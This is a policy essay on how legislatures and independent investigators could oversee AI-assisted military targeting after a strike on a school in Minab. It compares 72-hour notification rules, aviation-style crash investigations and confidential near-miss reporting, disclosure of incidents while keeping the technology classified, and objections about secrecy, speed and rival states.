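One proposal for reform is based on Canada's rules, with an added duty to notify. A Canadian minister can block a review of a current operation if the review would do harm, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. If the duty to notify depended on a formal finding, governments could evade it by never making the finding, so the law would have to make the authorisation itself trigger the duty.

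The US already has a stricter deadline for some operations. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of sensitive military operations. Malik and colleagues describe this category as centred on killing or capturing specific people, so a strike on a building from a target list probably falls outside it.

The 72-hour notice would not have revealed the outdated record for Minab before the strike. As written, it would not cover Maven, because a person approves each attack. If Congress extended it to decision support and counted the 72 hours from each strike, legislators might not be notified until three days after the strike. In a court filing in June, a Pentagon official said that xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. At an even pace, US forces would have hit 1,500 of those targets before the first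 notice was due. If the 72 hours began when the Pentagon adopted the software, legislators would learn about the software much earlier, but would learn nothing about individual buildings.

Before a planned campaign, the Pentagon could tell the committee how many fixed targets nobody had checked against a recent image. Cleared committee staff could also check a random sample of the target list. If 10 of 1,000 entries were outdated, a sample of 100 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Finding one should be enough to make the Pentagon recheck the rest. But the sample would have only a 10% chance of including the entry for one particular school.

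### Investigating strikes like plane crashes

International aviation rules require an independent investigation after an airliner crashes, to prevent further accidents rather than to assign blame. The investigators get the flight recorders and should issue a preliminary report within 30 days. Sahoo proposes an aviation-style system for reporting military AI incidents between states, so that one army does not mistake another's malfunction for a deliberate escalation. Responsible Statecraft proposes independent investigators with binding access to evidence, which is closer to a crash investigation.

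After Minab, a 30-day deadline would have fallen on 30 March, while US forces were still striking Iran. A short report that an outdated record had led to the strike would have come too late for the school, but it could have prompted commanders to recheck similar sites.

Aviation also has a way to catch problems before a crash. In the US, pilots and mechanics can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If the analyst who noticed the changes at the Minab school in 2019 could have reported them to a similar outside office, that office could have pressed the Pentagon to correct the entry years before the war. The aviation model is therefore more likely than the 72-hour notice to reveal an outdated record in time. But the office might receive thousands of reports, and would need access to the target list to know which were urgent.

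The repository in the Senate bill is similar but narrower, because it would document only failures of autonomous weapons and military AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the Minab strike, so the Pentagon might leave the strike out. Crash investigators avoid this problem because they open a case after a crash and work out the cause later. Investigators of military AI should likewise open a case whenever there is a credible report of civilian harm, whether or not anyone suspects the software.

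Strikes are in some ways harder to investigate than crashes. The site is often in enemy territory, so investigators would depend heavily on logs, videos and interviews. Protecting witnesses from blame is also hard to justify when UN investigators see reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime. Armies could run separate inquiries into safety and guilt, as the US Air Force does after serious aircraft accidents. The safety inquiry would keep witness statements confidential, while prosecutors gathered their own evidence.

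### Disclosing the incident but keeping the technology secret

Sahoo also suggests that armies should keep technical details classified but tell civilian overseers that an incident happened, who was accountable and what they did to correct the problem. The public would get combined statistics on how well people had kept control of military AI systems.

In the Minab case, the Pentagon could have said within weeks that a US missile had hit the school, that the target record was out of date and that staff were rechecking similar records. That would not have revealed how Maven ranks targets or which satellites supply its images, and it might have spared the families months of official doubt about who was responsible. But this proposal applies only after an incident, and it prevents another only if someone checks that the army has carried out the remedy.

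Sahoo's framework requires a review when a score for human control falls too low, which is a weak trigger. The score combines six measures, including the gap between the software's confidence in an assessment and the operator's. At Minab, the software and its users apparently relied on the same false record, so measuring their disagreement would not have revealed the error. Reports of civilian harm would be a better trigger here too.

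### Secrecy, speed and rivals

Governments can object that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Malik and colleagues reply that their notice contains conclusions, not evidence, and that some committees already handle secrets in closed session. The objection is stronger against disclosures before a strike. A list of unchecked targets would show Iran where US intelligence was weak, and even the number of them could help it. Such figures should therefore go only to cleared legislators and their staff. After a strike, the case for secrecy is weaker because the enemy knows which building the missile hit.

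The objection that oversight is too slow applies to checks before an attack, not to notices or investigations afterwards. A crew that has found a mobile missile launcher may have only minutes to strike, which is too little time for a committee to review the decision. But if their own side starts the war, planners can recheck fixed targets, such as buildings in a town, beforehand. The law requires only precautions that are feasible in the circumstances, but Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use the lack of time to excuse skipping precautions.

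Rival states may not accept these duties. Malik and colleagues note that China, for instance, has no oversight body comparable to the committees in Washington or London. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that Western limits on military AI are strategically defensible only alongside international commitments that others can verify. Otherwise, one side bears the disadvantages of the limits and the wider benefits never appear.

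This argument is persuasive when applied to limits on what weapons may do, because an army that gives up a capability may lose battles to one that keeps it. It is much weaker when applied to a duty to explain strikes afterwards, which doesn't reduce what an army's weapons can do. Checking old target records also helps the army that does it, because a missile that hits a school could have been used on a military target. International verification would be difficult because software is easy to copy, but a legislature can require its own army to check and explain its strikes without waiting for a treaty.
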